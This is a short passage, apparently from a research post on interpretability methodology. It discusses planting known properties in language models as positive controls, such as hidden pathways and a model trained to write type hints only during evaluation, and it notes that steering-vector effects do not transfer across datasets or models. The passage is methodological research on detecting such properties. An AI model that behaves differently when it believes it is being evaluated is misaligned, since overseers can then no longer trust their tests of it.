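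Researchers can get closer to the real problem by planting one known property in an ordinary language model. Examples include Liu and Chen's hidden pathways and the model trained to write type hints during evaluation. Positive controls for steering, such as a vector that makes a model write French, serve a similar purpose. A planted property may still be easier to find or change than one that arose in ordinary training.

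A successful calibration also doesn't supply a correction factor for other experiments. The effect of Donnelly and colleagues' steering vector varied greatly between datasets even within one model, so a researcher can't use a figure from a small open model to correct a result from Claude or GPT.
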